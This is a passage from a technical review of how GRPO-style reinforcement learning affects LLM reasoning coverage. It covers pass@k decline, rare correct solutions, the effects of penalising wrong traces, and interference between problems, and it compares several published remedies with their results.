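The dip and recovery in pass@256 match the shape the formula predicts, but there are reasons to doubt that missed samples fully explain them. The model trained with groups of two gained 25 points in pass@1, almost as much as the others, so it can't have kept its coverage just by barely changing. By the formula, when m = 0.5, groups of 32 still miss a correct set with a probability of 0.004 about 88% of the time, so better sampling of very rare traces is unlikely to account for the whole recovery from 64.1 to 70.1. The team also selected checkpoints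 by pass@1, so the models may have trained for different lengths of time, and longer training tends to reduce coverage. Yang also found no consistent effect of group size between 4 and 16 on a smaller model.

### Giving less weight to problems the model mostly solves

A training program cannot tell which correct traces it failed to draw. It does know how many of the N traces were correct, and Plyusov and colleagues use that number as a rough guide. Their method, F-GRPO, multiplies every advantage in a group by

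(1 − share correct)^γ

This is called a focal weight, after a similar device in image recognition. The exponent γ was usually 0.5. At that value, with eight traces per group (N = 8), a group with one correct trace keeps 94% of its usual weight, and a group with seven keeps 35%.

At N = 8, the weight raised Qwen2.5-7B's average pass@256 under plain GRPO from 64.1 to 70.3, which is about the base model's score of 70.5. Pass@1 rose from 37.3 to 38.6. The weight also improved pass@256 with two GRPO variants, from 69.3 to 72.5 with DAPO, which uses looser clipping, and from 73.2 to 76.8 with CISPO, which caps the weight on each token's gradient instead of cutting the gradient off. Qwen3-4B-Base and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct also improved in pass@256 under all three algorithms.

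Much of that recovery may come from smaller updates. The focal weight shrinks advantages overall, so Plyusov and colleagues also ran ordinary GRPO with the learning rate cut to 68% of its usual value, to match the average reduction. That run scored 69.2 at pass@256, a gain of 5.1 points compared with F-GRPO's 6.2. Its pass@1 was 37.8, compared with 38.6 for F-GRPO, so choosing which problems get smaller updates also seems to help.

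When Lochab and colleagues tested F-GRPO independently on three models, average pass@64 rose by 1.5 to 3.2 points over GRPO, but pass@1 fell by 0.7 to 2.7 points. They trained on about 10,000 problems, a quarter as many as Plyusov and colleagues, and used two different starting models, so the gain in pass@1 that Plyusov and colleagues found may depend on the set-up.

The focal weight is also an indirect test of crowding out. It applies equally to every trace in a group, so it doesn't favour a rare correct trace over a common one. On problems where it weakens updates, the common solution's lead over the rare one has less chance to grow, but the whole model also changes less. Either effect could explain a better pass@256. The team also compared the rare traces directly, taking the five least likely correct traces for each of 97 problems that had at least 100 different ones. On 77 of these problems,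 the five had a larger share of the total probability of correct traces under F-GRPO than under GRPO.

### Rare proofs in Lean

In the experiments above, training can fail to reinforce a rare trace because no group contains it. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) found that training often fails to reinforce rare correct traces even when it samples them. The paper uses Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check line by line. A proof that passes is correct throughout, so flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer earns no reward.

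One experiment applied GRPO to DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a model already trained to write Lean proofs, using 9,600 theorems with 32 attempts at each. On 200 held-out theorems, GRPO clearly improved the success rate when the model had up to about 16 attempts per theorem. With several hundred attempts, the trained model did worse than the original model.

To find out which proofs training had reinforced, He and colleagues ranked the 32 attempts at each of the first 800 theorems by their probability under the initial model. For each rank, they counted how many correct proofs had become more likely by the end of training. Correct proofs near the top of the ranking often became more likely. Those at the bottom almost never did, although passing the checker gave them a positive advantage whenever their group contained a failure. They call this pattern rank bias. It also appeared in a toy task where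 a small neural network chose among 128 actions.

Rank in this measurement may partly reflect length. A proof's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the lowest-ranked proofs are probably also the longest. The measurement also compares the initial model with the final one, so it includes the effects of later updates for some 8,800 other theorems. A rare proof's probability may have risen at first and then fallen back during those updates.

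Rank bias puzzled He and colleagues because the GRPO objective does not itself favour likely solutions. The objective multiplies each trace's advantage by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and the usual clipping gives no extra credit for raising the ratio above about 1.2. Two correct proofs in a group therefore contribute equally if both become 20% more likely. The rare proof needs a much smaller absolute increase in probability to reach that point, so if anything it should be easier to raise. He and colleagues suspect the bias comes from the optimiser.

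The softmax example suggests how that could happen. The objective describes a fully optimised model, but training normally takes one small step per batch and then draws new traces. If ten of the proofs in a group share an approach, their gradients point in similar directions and add up. A proof unlike the others has only its own gradient, which the updates from the other ten may counteract. This explanation is a guess, since nobody has separated the contributions of the individual proofs in these runs.

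One remedy, tested by He and colleagues, is to take two or three optimisation passes over each batch instead of one. The likely proofs may reach the clipping limit in the first pass and stop contributing, so later passes would act mostly on the proofs that have not yet reached it. The extra passes did make training reinforce rare proofs more often, although likely proofs still had the advantage. They also slowed training, because each pass took about 70 seconds per batch, on top of 120 seconds for writing and checking the proofs. With four passes, training became unstable.

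Their more direct remedy, the unlikeliness reward, pays less for likely proofs. A wrong proof still gets 0. A correct proof gets

1 − 0.25 × (G − rank)/G

where G is the group size and rank 0 is the likeliest attempt. The likeliest attempt gets 0.75 if it is correct, and the least likely gets nearly 1. If almost every proof in the group is correct, 0.75 is below the group's average, so the update actively lowers the probability of the likeliest correct proof. With two passes per batch, this reward reversed the bias, and rare correct proofs became more likely to gain than common ones.

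The table shows how many of the 9,600 training theorems each version solved at least once in 32 attempts. Each run went through the theorems only once, so the model had not trained on a theorem before attempting it.

| Version | Theorems solved |
|---|---|
| Initial model, no training | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 7,860 |
| GRPO, two passes | 8,008 |
| GRPO, three passes | 8,006 |
| Unlikeliness reward, one pass | 8,023 |
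| Unlikeliness reward, two passes | 8,065 |

The best version gained 358 theorems over the initial model, more than twice GRPO's gain of 153. On the held-out theorems, the unlikeliness reward also improved success at large numbers of attempts but slightly lowered scores at one and two attempts. All four modified versions penalized moving away from the initial model five times as strongly as the GRPO run did. He and colleagues tested the stronger penalty separately and found that it stopped the decline at large k but brought little improvement over the initial model, so it probably doesn't account for most of the gain.

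Results outside Lean are mixed. Gai and colleagues report that the unlikeliness reward works on some tasks but fails on mathematical reasoning. In the comparison by Plyusov and colleagues, the reward raised Qwen2.5-7B's pass@256 from 64.1 to 69.1 and left pass@1 almost unchanged. Cutting the learning rate had about the same effect. He and colleagues caution that a model that writes long chains of reasoning may behave differently from one that writes short proofs.

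### Losing variety and losing coverage

Losing a method on one problem does not lower pass@k on that problem if the total probability of a correct answer rises, as in the earlier example of coordinates and reflections. In the softmax example that starts from 0.50, 0.02 and 0.48, the chance of solving the problem in two attempts rises from 77% to over 99.9% while the rare correct answer nearly disappears. Lochab and colleagues present crowding out as the explanation for the trade-off between pass@1 and pass@k, but crowding out lowers coverage only if training also suppresses the rare method on other problems that need it.

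Lochab and colleagues' method provides some indirect evidence that this happens. It keeps each problem's total positive advantage the same as in GRPO but shifts it from more likely correct traces to less likely ones. On three models, average pass@64 was 3.5 to 4.8 points higher than with GRPO. Pass@1 was nearly the same on two of the models and 2.0 points lower on the third. The correct solutions to each problem also had fewer equations in common. Pass@64 must have improved because the models succeeded more often on some problems, perhaps because less common methods remained available there. However, the experiment does not trace any particular method from one problem to another. Plyusov and colleagues also saw pass@k fall during training on mazes with only one correct route each, and a loss of variety among correct routes cannot explain that fall.

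## What penalising wrong answers does to correct reasoning

When a group contains both correct and wrong traces, a GRPO update raises the probability of the correct ones and lowers the probability of the wrong ones. The probability removed from wrong traces has to go to other traces. Penalties protect coverage if that probability goes to correct traces the model seldom produces, but speed up sharpening if it goes to whatever the model already favoured. Researchers have found evidence of both effects, and the way softmax redistributes probability explains much of the difference.

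### Where the probability goes

Take a model that chooses among three complete answers to one problem: a common wrong answer W1 with probability 0.6, a less common wrong answer W2 with 0.3, and the correct answer with 0.1. The model draws a wrong answer s, and the update penalises it with an advantage of −1. This lowers the logit of s by 1 − p_s and raises every other logit by that answer's own probability. As in the earlier softmax examples, a rising logit does not guarantee a rising probability. YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization*, work out the result for the choice of a single token, and it holds equally for whole answers. For every answer i other than s,

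change in log p_i = p_s + p_i − C, where C = Σ_j p_j²

In this example C is 0.46. The table gives the changes per unit of step size. The last column weights each penalty by how often the model draws that wrong answer.

| Answer | Probability | Penalise W1 | Penalise W2 | Average over draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 (wrong) | 0.6 | −0.26 | +0.44 | −0.024 |
| W2 (wrong) | 0.3 | +0.44 | −0.86 | +0.006 |
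| Correct | 0.1 | +0.24 | −0.06 | +0.126 |

Penalising W2 makes the correct answer less likely and W1, the more common mistake, more likely. Penalising W1 makes the correct answer more likely, because W1's probability of 0.6 is above C, and penalising any answer with a probability above C raises the probability of all the others. The model draws W1 twice as often as W2, so the average effect on the correct answer is positive.

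For small enough steps, penalties on freshly drawn wrong answers always raise total success on average, but they can still lower the probability of a particular correct answer. In the previous section's example, a common correct answer had probability 0.50, a rare correct one had 0.02, and 48 wrong answers had 0.01 each, so C is about 0.255. A penalty on any one of the wrong answers changes the common correct answer by +0.255 and the rare one by −0.225. The model draws a wrong answer 48% of the time, so the rare correct answer changes by −0.108 on average, the same fall as under the full update.

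### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named this pattern the squeezing effect. They studied Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. Several groups had noticed that long DPO training made even the preferred responses less likely. Ren and Sutherland tracked a range of similar responses and found that none of them became more likely either, so the lost probability must have moved to responses outside that range.

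They find that a penalty moves most of the probability it removes to the most likely remaining output. They prove for a softmax model that the penalised output always loses probability and that the most likely remaining output always gains. Other likely outputs tend to gain and unlikely ones tend to lose. The effect is strongest when one output already has a high probability and the penalty falls on an unlikely one. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.90 and ten others have 0.01 each. For a small update to the logits, penalising one of the ten changes the log-probability of each of the other nine by about −0.79 times the step size, and that of the top token by about +0.10 times the step size. If one of those nine begins a rare correct solution, that solution becomes less likely too.

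DPO often uses responses that people or another model wrote, and the model in training may assign them very low probability. RLVR penalises the model's own traces, and Ren and Sutherland expect less squeezing there because a model mostly generates text to which it assigns high probability. But a trace can contain thousands of tokens, and some of them will be unlikely.

YSS and colleagues trained SmolLM3-3B on mathematics problems, allowing only one kind of update per run. When they penalised only unlikely tokens (those with a probability below C), the reward often improved early and then collapsed as the model's text became confident and repetitive. Penalising only likely tokens caused the opposite failure, with increasingly random text. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, strengthened penalties instead of isolating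 them and found the same pattern. Heavier penalties on unlikely tokens reduced entropy, while heavier penalties on likely tokens raised it.

### Sound steps in traces that fail

So far each answer has been a single choice. A real trace is a long series of steps, and GRPO gives all of them the same advantage. If a mistake near the end makes the answer wrong, GRPO therefore penalises all the steps before it too.

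*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a wrong answer reached by mostly correct reasoning. The problem asks how many primes below 30 are odd. One wrong trace lists the primes correctly and sets out to intersect them with the odd numbers, but its list of odd numbers stops at 27, so it leaves out 29 and counts eight instead of nine. The method is sound, but the update penalises every token in the trace. In another of the paper's examples, the answer is right but in the wrong format, so the checker marks it wrong. *InT* (2026), which studies how to assign credit within a trace, finds that wrong traces often begin correctly and can contain many correct steps before the first error.

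Correct traces in the same group partly offset these penalties. If several traces share an opening word for word, the net push on that opening is the sum of their advantages. With n such traces, this equals

n × (success rate of these traces − success rate of the group) / std

A sound opening therefore loses probability only if the traces that begin with it succeed less often than the group as a whole. Rare approaches are likely to succeed less often, because a model that seldom uses a method may also seldom finish it correctly.

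Suppose 12 of 16 traces use a familiar method, of which six succeed, and the other four use a less familiar method, of which one succeeds. Each correct trace gets an advantage of +1.13 and each wrong one −0.88. The advantages sum to +1.51 for the familiar method and −1.51 for the less familiar one. The update still makes the one successful continuation of the less familiar method more likely, so the model may get better at finishing that method while becoming less likely to start it.

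The update is right for pass@1 on this problem because the familiar method works twice as often. It does harm if it also makes the model less likely to use the unfamiliar method on a problem that needs it. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) argues that penalising good ideas when the final answer is wrong reduces the reward for exploring, so the model may stop exploring and use only what already works.

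### Lazy likelihood displacement

Deng and colleagues measured how much penalties on wrong traces hold back correct ones. They call the effect lazy likelihood displacement. It occurs for a problem x and a correct trace y⁺ when

ln π_after(y⁺|x) < ln π_before(y⁺|x) + ε

where ε is zero or a small positive number. The definition therefore covers correct traces that gain too little as well as those that lose probability.

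They drew eight traces per problem and kept the problems with both correct and wrong traces. For each problem, they started from the original model, made a single GRPO update on that problem alone, and measured the average change in the log-probability of its correct traces. They then repeated the update without the penalties for wrong traces. With a 1.5B DeepSeek model on AIME problems, GRPO made correct traces less likely on a significant share of the problems. With two small Qwen models on MATH, the log-probability of many correct traces barely rose. Removing the penalties generally made the gains much larger, often several times as large. On some problems, however, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's correct traces gained more with the penalties.

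Because each measurement used one problem and one update, neither long training nor training on other problems can explain these results. But the measurements cover only the correct traces in the sample, so the model's total chance of solving the problem could rise even if those traces became less likely.

Their theorem compares the model's internal representations, the vectors it computes from the text so far and uses to predict the next token. A correct trace is held back more when its representations resemble those in the wrong traces and the model's prediction errors at those points are also similar. Resemblance to correct traces in the group has the opposite effect. GRPO's advantages sum to zero, so the correct and wrong traces carry equal total weight, and the outcome depends largely on whether a trace more closely resembles the correct traces or the wrong ones. A rare correct trace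 should be especially likely to be held back, because it may have little in common with the other correct traces.

The proof makes the simplifying assumption that the network's representations can take any value. To check the theorem, Deng and colleagues used it to predict which ten problems would show the smallest gains. For the DeepSeek model, which was tested on 57 problems, five of the ten predictions were correct. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, tested on 47, six were correct. Random guessing would get about two right in each case.

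Their remedy, NTHR, scores each token in a wrong trace by how much penalising it is expected to hurt the correct traces, and reduces the penalty on the highest-scoring tokens. In the primes example, these included "odd", "prime" and "intersection". In the single-update test, correct traces gained more on every problem than under GRPO. Removing penalties from the same number of randomly chosen tokens helped only modestly.

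The benefit after full training is less certain. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, with one answer per problem.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO without penalties | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 41.14 | 39.84 | 41.94 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.88 | not tested | 36.30 |

Most of the gain over GRPO comes from solving one more AIME problem with the 1.5B model and five more AMC problems with the 3B model. Removing the penalties altogether lowered accuracy, even though the probability of correct traces had risen more without them in the single-update tests. A rise in the probability of known correct traces is therefore a poor predictor of overall accuracy. These scores also don't show what happened to coverage, because they are based on only one attempt per problem.

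### From single answers to search agents

The problem is more severe in search agents, models that answer a question by querying a search engine, reading the results and searching again if necessary. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends the definition to these agents by adding up the log-probability changes over all the model's actions. The sum excludes the search results, which the model does not write.

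They give two conditions under which penalising wrong traces can make correct actions less likely: the model assigns the wrong traces low probability, and their representations resemble those of correct traces. Search makes both conditions more likely. Search results differ from the model's own text, which lowers the probability of the text it writes next. Wrong traces also often begin with a good search, so they can resemble correct ones. By step 140 of a run with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, about 60% of the wrong traces had a first search that returned the same documents as a correct trace.

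At first the probability of correct traces stayed flat as the reward rose. Between about steps 60 and 120 it declined slowly while the reward kept rising. The probability then fell sharply, gradients grew very large, and training collapsed. In single-update tests on models from steps 120 to 140, more than half of the problems had correct traces that lost probability. Deng and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which less likely traces produce larger penalties, which make them even less likely.

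The proposed fix, LLDS, adds a penalty whenever an action becomes less likely overall, and applies it only to the tokens responsible for the drop. Average scores on seven question-answering benchmarks were 45.2% higher than with GRPO for a 3B model and 37.1% higher for a 7B model. Much of this gain probably comes from avoiding the collapse.

In *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) estimated how many of the penalised steps were good. They counted an intermediate search as probably correct if every document it returned also appeared in a correct trace. For Qwen2.5-7B, 43.97% of penalised searches met this test, and the share was higher in the early rounds. Their method reduces the penalty on a search in proportion to the share of its documents that correct traces also found, and increases the rewards for correct final answers to balance the penalties.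 When they compared methods on Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary GRPO averaged 49.15 on a word-overlap score, and its training collapsed at step 58 of 205. The fix by Deng and colleagues averaged 54.70 and their own method 56.70, and neither collapsed.

This kind of collapse differs from pass@k inversion. Entropy rises before the collapse, and the model eventually can no longer write coherent text, so single-attempt accuracy falls too. The collapse is strong evidence that penalties can damage correct steps, but not that they cause the usual loss of coverage in mathematics.

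### Training on only successes or only failures

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, found that training only on penalties did not reduce coverage, which suggests that penalties are not the main cause of lost coverage. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 MATH training problems, with eight traces per problem. One version learned only from correct traces and another only from wrong ones. The scores are percentages, calculated from 256 traces per test problem.

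| Version | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | AIME 2025, k = 256 | AMC23, k = 1 | AMC23, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Positive-only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Negative-only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| Weighted | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

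Negative-only training, which never reinforces correct traces, raised pass@1 nearly as much as GRPO and matched or beat the base model's pass@k at every k up to 256. Positive-only training also raised pass@1, but its pass@k fell below the base model's from k = 4 on MATH and k = 8 on AMC23. The weighted version uses both correct and incorrect traces but cuts the reward for correct ones to a tenth.

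The AIME differences are small, since scores of 53.3 and 46.7 correspond to 16 and 14 problems out of 30. The 5.7-point loss on MATH under positive-only training is firmer evidence. Entropy on the test problems also dropped quickly under positive-only training, but stayed close to the base model's under negative-only training.

Negative-only training lost its advantage over GRPO with Qwen3-4B, which Zhu and colleagues trained in the mode where it answers without first reasoning at length. On MATH, negative-only training scored 94.0 with one attempt and 98.0 with 64, while GRPO scored 93.9 and 98.2. Positive-only training brought no improvement and lowered pass@k on MATH and AMC23.

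Zhu and colleagues explain their result with the same softmax arithmetic that produces squeezing. A penalty raises the other logits in proportion to their probabilities, which they describe as moving probability to plausible alternatives. Likely alternatives do gain probability, but an unlikely one can lose probability even as its logit rises, as the correct answer did when the update penalised W2.

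### Why the two halves behave differently

In the simplest theory, penalising every wrong draw has the same average effect as rewarding every correct draw by an equal amount, because rewards of 0 and −1 differ from rewards of 1 and 0 only by a constant, which cancels out on average. In the three-answer example, both methods change the correct answer by +0.126 on average, and their average changes for W1 and W2 also match. Any difference in practice must come from small samples, from taking several steps on one batch, or from details of the loss.

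One plausible source is noise on problems that the model has already learned. If every trace for a problem is correct, the average positive-only update is zero. But each individual update still raises the probability of the correct traces that the model happened to draw, which allows the chance drift described in the previous section. Negative-only training makes no update on such a problem. Zhu and colleagues found that the share of problems with eight correct traces out of eight rose fastest under positive-only training, which would give this drift many chances to occur. They did not test this explanation directly.

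Results from a different positive-only method also suggest that learning only from successes is less harmful when training stops reinforcing problems the model already solves. YSS and colleagues subtract the group's average reward before dropping the wrong traces, so correct traces on a nearly solved problem get very little weight, and a group with no failures produces no update. With SmolLM3-3B, this method reached a pass@16 of 81.02 on a mathematics benchmark, level with the best method they compared it with. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B had a lower pass@1 with this method than with GRPO, but it solved 76.7% of the problems within 32 attempts, compared with 70.0% for GRPO. These comparisons leave out the base model, so they don't establish that training preserved its coverage.

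The loss that Zhu and colleagues write down also, unusually, scales each token's update by the token's probability. This makes penalties on unlikely tokens, which squeeze most, very small. The scaling could explain part of their result, but probably not all of it, because a later experiment with GRPO's usual loss also preserved coverage.

### The two-stage account

That experiment comes from Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*. They propose that training first narrows a model's abilities and can later widen them. Their toy model has three possible actions: a common one with a moderate reward, a rare one with a higher reward, and one with no reward.

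In the first stage, the model mostly samples the common rewarded action and the unrewarded one. The common action gains probability at the unrewarded action's expense, and the rare action's probability hardly changes. In the second stage, the common action is close to its maximum probability, so its growth slows. When the rare action appears in the same group as the common one, it has the higher reward, so its advantage is positive and the common action's is negative. The update then penalises the common action, as it earlier penalised the unrewarded one, and the rare action becomes more likely.

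This second stage requires the rare action to have a higher reward. With a 0/1 checker, two correct answers get the same reward, so a group containing only those two produces no update. Yao and colleagues argue that the ratio of new to old probabilities in GRPO's objective can still separate them, but on fresh samples that ratio is 1 for both answers. The account makes more sense for steps than for complete answers. If a common first step leads to a correct answer 70% of the time and a rare one 95% of the time, training should eventually favour the rare one, provided the model still samples it often enough.

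In the long runs by Yue and colleagues, pass@256 was still falling when training ended. A second stage, in which it recovers, might begin later, or only with methods that preserve rare steps.

To preserve rare correct solutions, Yao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with only the negative half of GRPO, which penalises wrong answers. The model solved 20 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems within 256 attempts, compared with 14 for both the base model and ordinary GRPO. Its pass@1 was 9.5%, compared with 9.2% under ordinary GRPO. On AIME 2024, however, both training methods solved 22 problems. The results support the view that penalties can preserve coverage, but they do not show a rare solution first stagnating and then growing.

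### When penalties preserve variety, and when they do damage

Penalties help most when they fall on a common mistake. The mistake's probability then spreads across the alternatives, including rare correct ones, and the updates stop once the model no longer makes the mistake. Zhu and colleagues had favourable conditions for this because their base model already solved 63% of the MATH test problems in one attempt, so its alternatives to a mistake were often good.

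Tang and colleagues tried the same approach with three models and a different mathematics training set, and got worse results. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, negative-only training only matched DAPO at 32 attempts. With a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, training on just the correct answers or just the wrong ones harmed reasoning. With Qwen3-8B-Base, negative-only training did not improve the model steadily, and the model ended up producing garbled text.

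Noise may again be part of the reason. When a model fails every attempt at a problem, negative-only training keeps pushing it away from whatever it wrote, with no correct trace to help identify the sound steps. Ordinary GRPO skips such problems. When some attempts succeed, it also rewards the correct traces, which helps offset the penalty on steps they share with wrong ones. *TTPO* (2026) applies GRPO only to wrong traces, so it needs another way to limit the penalty on correct steps. It penalises only half of the tokens in each trace, mainly those to which the model gave low probability, on the assumption that likely tokens are usually correct.

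This protects common sound steps, but it concentrates the penalties where squeezing is strongest. A rare sound step in a failed trace gets no protection, because probability alone can't distinguish it from a mistake. NTHR instead compares the failed trace with correct traces from the same group, so it can protect a rare step only if one of those correct traces contains a similar step.

The best balance between rewards and penalties also seems to depend on the model and data. Zhu and colleagues weighted correct traces a tenth as much as wrong ones, while Tang and colleagues got their best validation results on Qwen2.5-Math-7B by weighting correct traces half as much as wrong ones. Neither group measured what happened to individual rare correct traces, so the preserved pass@k in the successful runs could come from rare methods surviving or from the model getting better at other ways of solving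 the same problems.

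## How learning easy problems lowers success on hard ones

In the Omni-MATH runs by Yue and colleagues, pass@256 fell even on test problems that the model never trained on, so updates made for other problems must have caused the fall. The result does not show which training problems caused this interference, or how. The leading explanation is that most updates come from problems the model already solves fairly often, and that some of these updates make correct solutions to harder problems less likely.

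### How an update for one problem reaches another

Suppose the model produces trace y on problem x, and the trace gets advantage A. With learning rate η, the update moves the parameters by ηA∇log π(y|x). A trace y' on a different problem x' depends on the same parameters, so its log-probability changes too:

Δ log π(y'|x') ≈ η × K × A, where K = ∇log π(y|x) · ∇log π(y'|x')

*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula for small learning rates, leaving out terms of order η². K measures how similar the two gradients are. It is positive if the parameter changes that make y more likely also make y' more likely, negative if they make y' less likely, and zero if they don't affect y'. A real update sums this effect over every trace in the batch.

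A correct trace y' can therefore lose probability in two ways. The update may reward a trace whose gradient opposes that of y', for example one that opens in prose when y' begins with Python code. Or it may penalise a trace whose gradient resembles that of y', such as a failed attempt that uses the same unusual method.

Gradients can also conflict when two problems look alike. Barakat and colleagues give a toy example in which an easy prompt and a hard one have nearly the same representation but need different answers. An update that makes the right answer to one prompt more likely also raises the probability of the wrong answer to the other.

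*GUPO* (2026) measured such conflicts in GRPO by comparing the gradients of different problems in the same small batch. Of 563 pairs, 262 (46.5%) pointed in partly opposite directions. Two random directions would also conflict about half the time, yet in a space with billions of dimensions they would hardly affect each other, so the count does not show how strong the conflicts were. Batches with many conflicts tended to improve the validation loss less, but this correlation does not establish that the conflicts were the cause.

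### Why partly solved problems supply most of the signal

For a group of N traces with m correct, the GRPO advantages from the first section combine into

(√(m(N − m)) / N) × (average gradient of the correct traces − average gradient of the wrong ones)

As group size grows, the factor in front approaches √(p(1 − p)), where p is the model's probability of solving the problem. This factor is largest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. The "easy" problems that dominate training are therefore the ones the model solves perhaps a third or two thirds of the time.

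If the gradient differences are of similar size, a problem with p = 0.5 gets five times the weight of one with p = 0.01 in very large groups. In groups of eight it gets about 18 times the weight, because most groups for the harder problem contain no correct trace. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) applies the same reasoning to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems, using 64 earlier attempts by Llama-3.1-8B at each. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would produce no gradient. Dividing by the standard deviation, which GRPO does and Dr. GRPO does not, raises the share of the gradient that goes to very easy and very hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%, so GRPO favours problems of medium difficulty less than a plain policy gradient does.

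Few problems stay near 50% accuracy for long. *MCPO* (2026) found that such problems, which received the largest weights, made up only a small part of its training set. According to *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026), easy problems improve first and their gradients then fade, while hard problems get occasional updates that clipping keeps small. When the easy problems stop contributing, the model still rarely solves the hard ones, so it has few correct traces to learn from.

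A weak signal by itself only slows learning. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 1,023 MATH problems, including a group of hard problems that earlier work had labelled unlearnable. The reward on that group still rose by 0.042 per 100 steps, compared with 0.112 for a middle group and 0.380 for the easy one. Success on a hard problem falls only if updates from other problems lower it by more than the problem's own updates raise it.

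Once the success rate p on a hard problem starts to fall, that problem produces updates less often, while the updates from other problems continue. The share of groups of eight samples that contain a correct trace drops from about 34% at p = 0.05 to 8% at p = 0.01.

### Ray interference

*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) described this feedback loop in reinforcement learning before anyone applied it to language models. The paper reduces the loop to two situations and two actions, with a different action correct in each situation. The policy has a separate parameter for each situation and one shared parameter that favours the same action in both. Learning the correct action in one situation moves the shared parameter towards the wrong action for the other, and the cosine between the two situations' gradients is always −1/2.

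Let E and H be the success probabilities in the easier and harder situations, with e = E(1 − E) and h = H(1 − H). Under exact updates with very small steps,

dE/dt = 2e² − eh

dH/dt = 2h² − eh

The squared terms come from each situation's own updates, and eh is the interference between the situations. H falls whenever 2h is smaller than e. Starting from E = 0.50 and H = 0.05, E rises at a rate of 0.113 and H falls at 0.007. In these equations, H drops to about 0.02 by the time E reaches 0.95, and only then is e small enough for H to start recovering. Even without further interference, H takes more than twice as long to reach 0.50 from 0.02 as it would from 0.05.

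Schaul and colleagues use the term "winner-take-all" for periods like this, when one component improves and the others stall or decline. These periods lead to plateaus in overall performance. With eight situations, the policy tends to learn the later ones one at a time, and each plateau is much longer than the last.

The plateaus in this small model require both interference between situations and a link between how well the policy performs and how much it learns. Removing either one eliminated the plateaus. Training a separate network for each situation removes the interference, while using supervised learning or choosing actions uniformly at random removes the link.

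GRPO's division by the standard deviation weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. If E is 0.50, a plain policy gradient lowers H whenever H is below about 0.146. With the division, the threshold drops to about 0.067.

The model differs from RLVR in one way that matters a great deal for coverage. Its hard situation always recovers eventually, because an exact update includes the correct action however unlikely it is. A language model learns only from the traces it samples, so if H gets low enough, it may never sample the correct trace again during the training run.

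### Following correct solutions through training

Nguyen, La and colleagues looked for this pattern in language models. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, its 7B version and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on about 40,000 mathematics problems, for 500 steps with eight traces per problem. Before training, they drew four responses per training problem from the base model as a probing set. During training, they recorded how the updates changed the log-probability of those responses.

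For the 1.5B model, average pass@1 over four benchmarks rose steadily, while pass@256 fell below the base model's after about 300 steps and kept falling. Over the same training, the updates increasingly changed the probing responses, and the correct ones became less likely. The other two models showed the same pattern.

The falling likelihood on the probing set is weaker evidence of interference between problems than it looks, because likelihood can also fall when one correct solution crowds out others to the same problem. The log-probability of a correct response is the log of the model's total probability of solving the problem plus the log of that response's share of that probability. Any change in the mix of correct solutions lowers the average of the second term over correct responses drawn from the base model. A model can therefore get better at a problem by settling on one solution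 while most of its old correct responses become less likely.

Nguyen and colleagues ran a further test on benchmark problems, which the model never trained on. For pairs of checkpoints from the same run, they compared the change in likelihood of the earlier checkpoint's correct solutions with the change in pass@128. The two changes were strongly correlated on all four benchmarks. Updates on the benchmark problems themselves can't explain this result, but the correlation doesn't establish that one change caused the other, because checkpoints further apart will tend to differ more on both measures whatever the cause.

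They also found that the problems on which accuracy fell tended to be those whose correct solutions had a low likelihood under the base model. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) likewise finds the losses concentrated on problems the base model seldom solves.

The table gives the results for the 7B model at the largest k. SELF is the team's own method.

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024, k = 1,024 | AIME 2025, k = 1,024 | MATH500, k = 256 | Minerva, k = 256 |
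|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 81.83 | 67.57 | 96.0 | 66.91 |
| GRPO | 84.77 | 58.60 | 92.8 | 60.66 |
| SELF | 89.62 | 72.0 | 97.80 | 71.70 |

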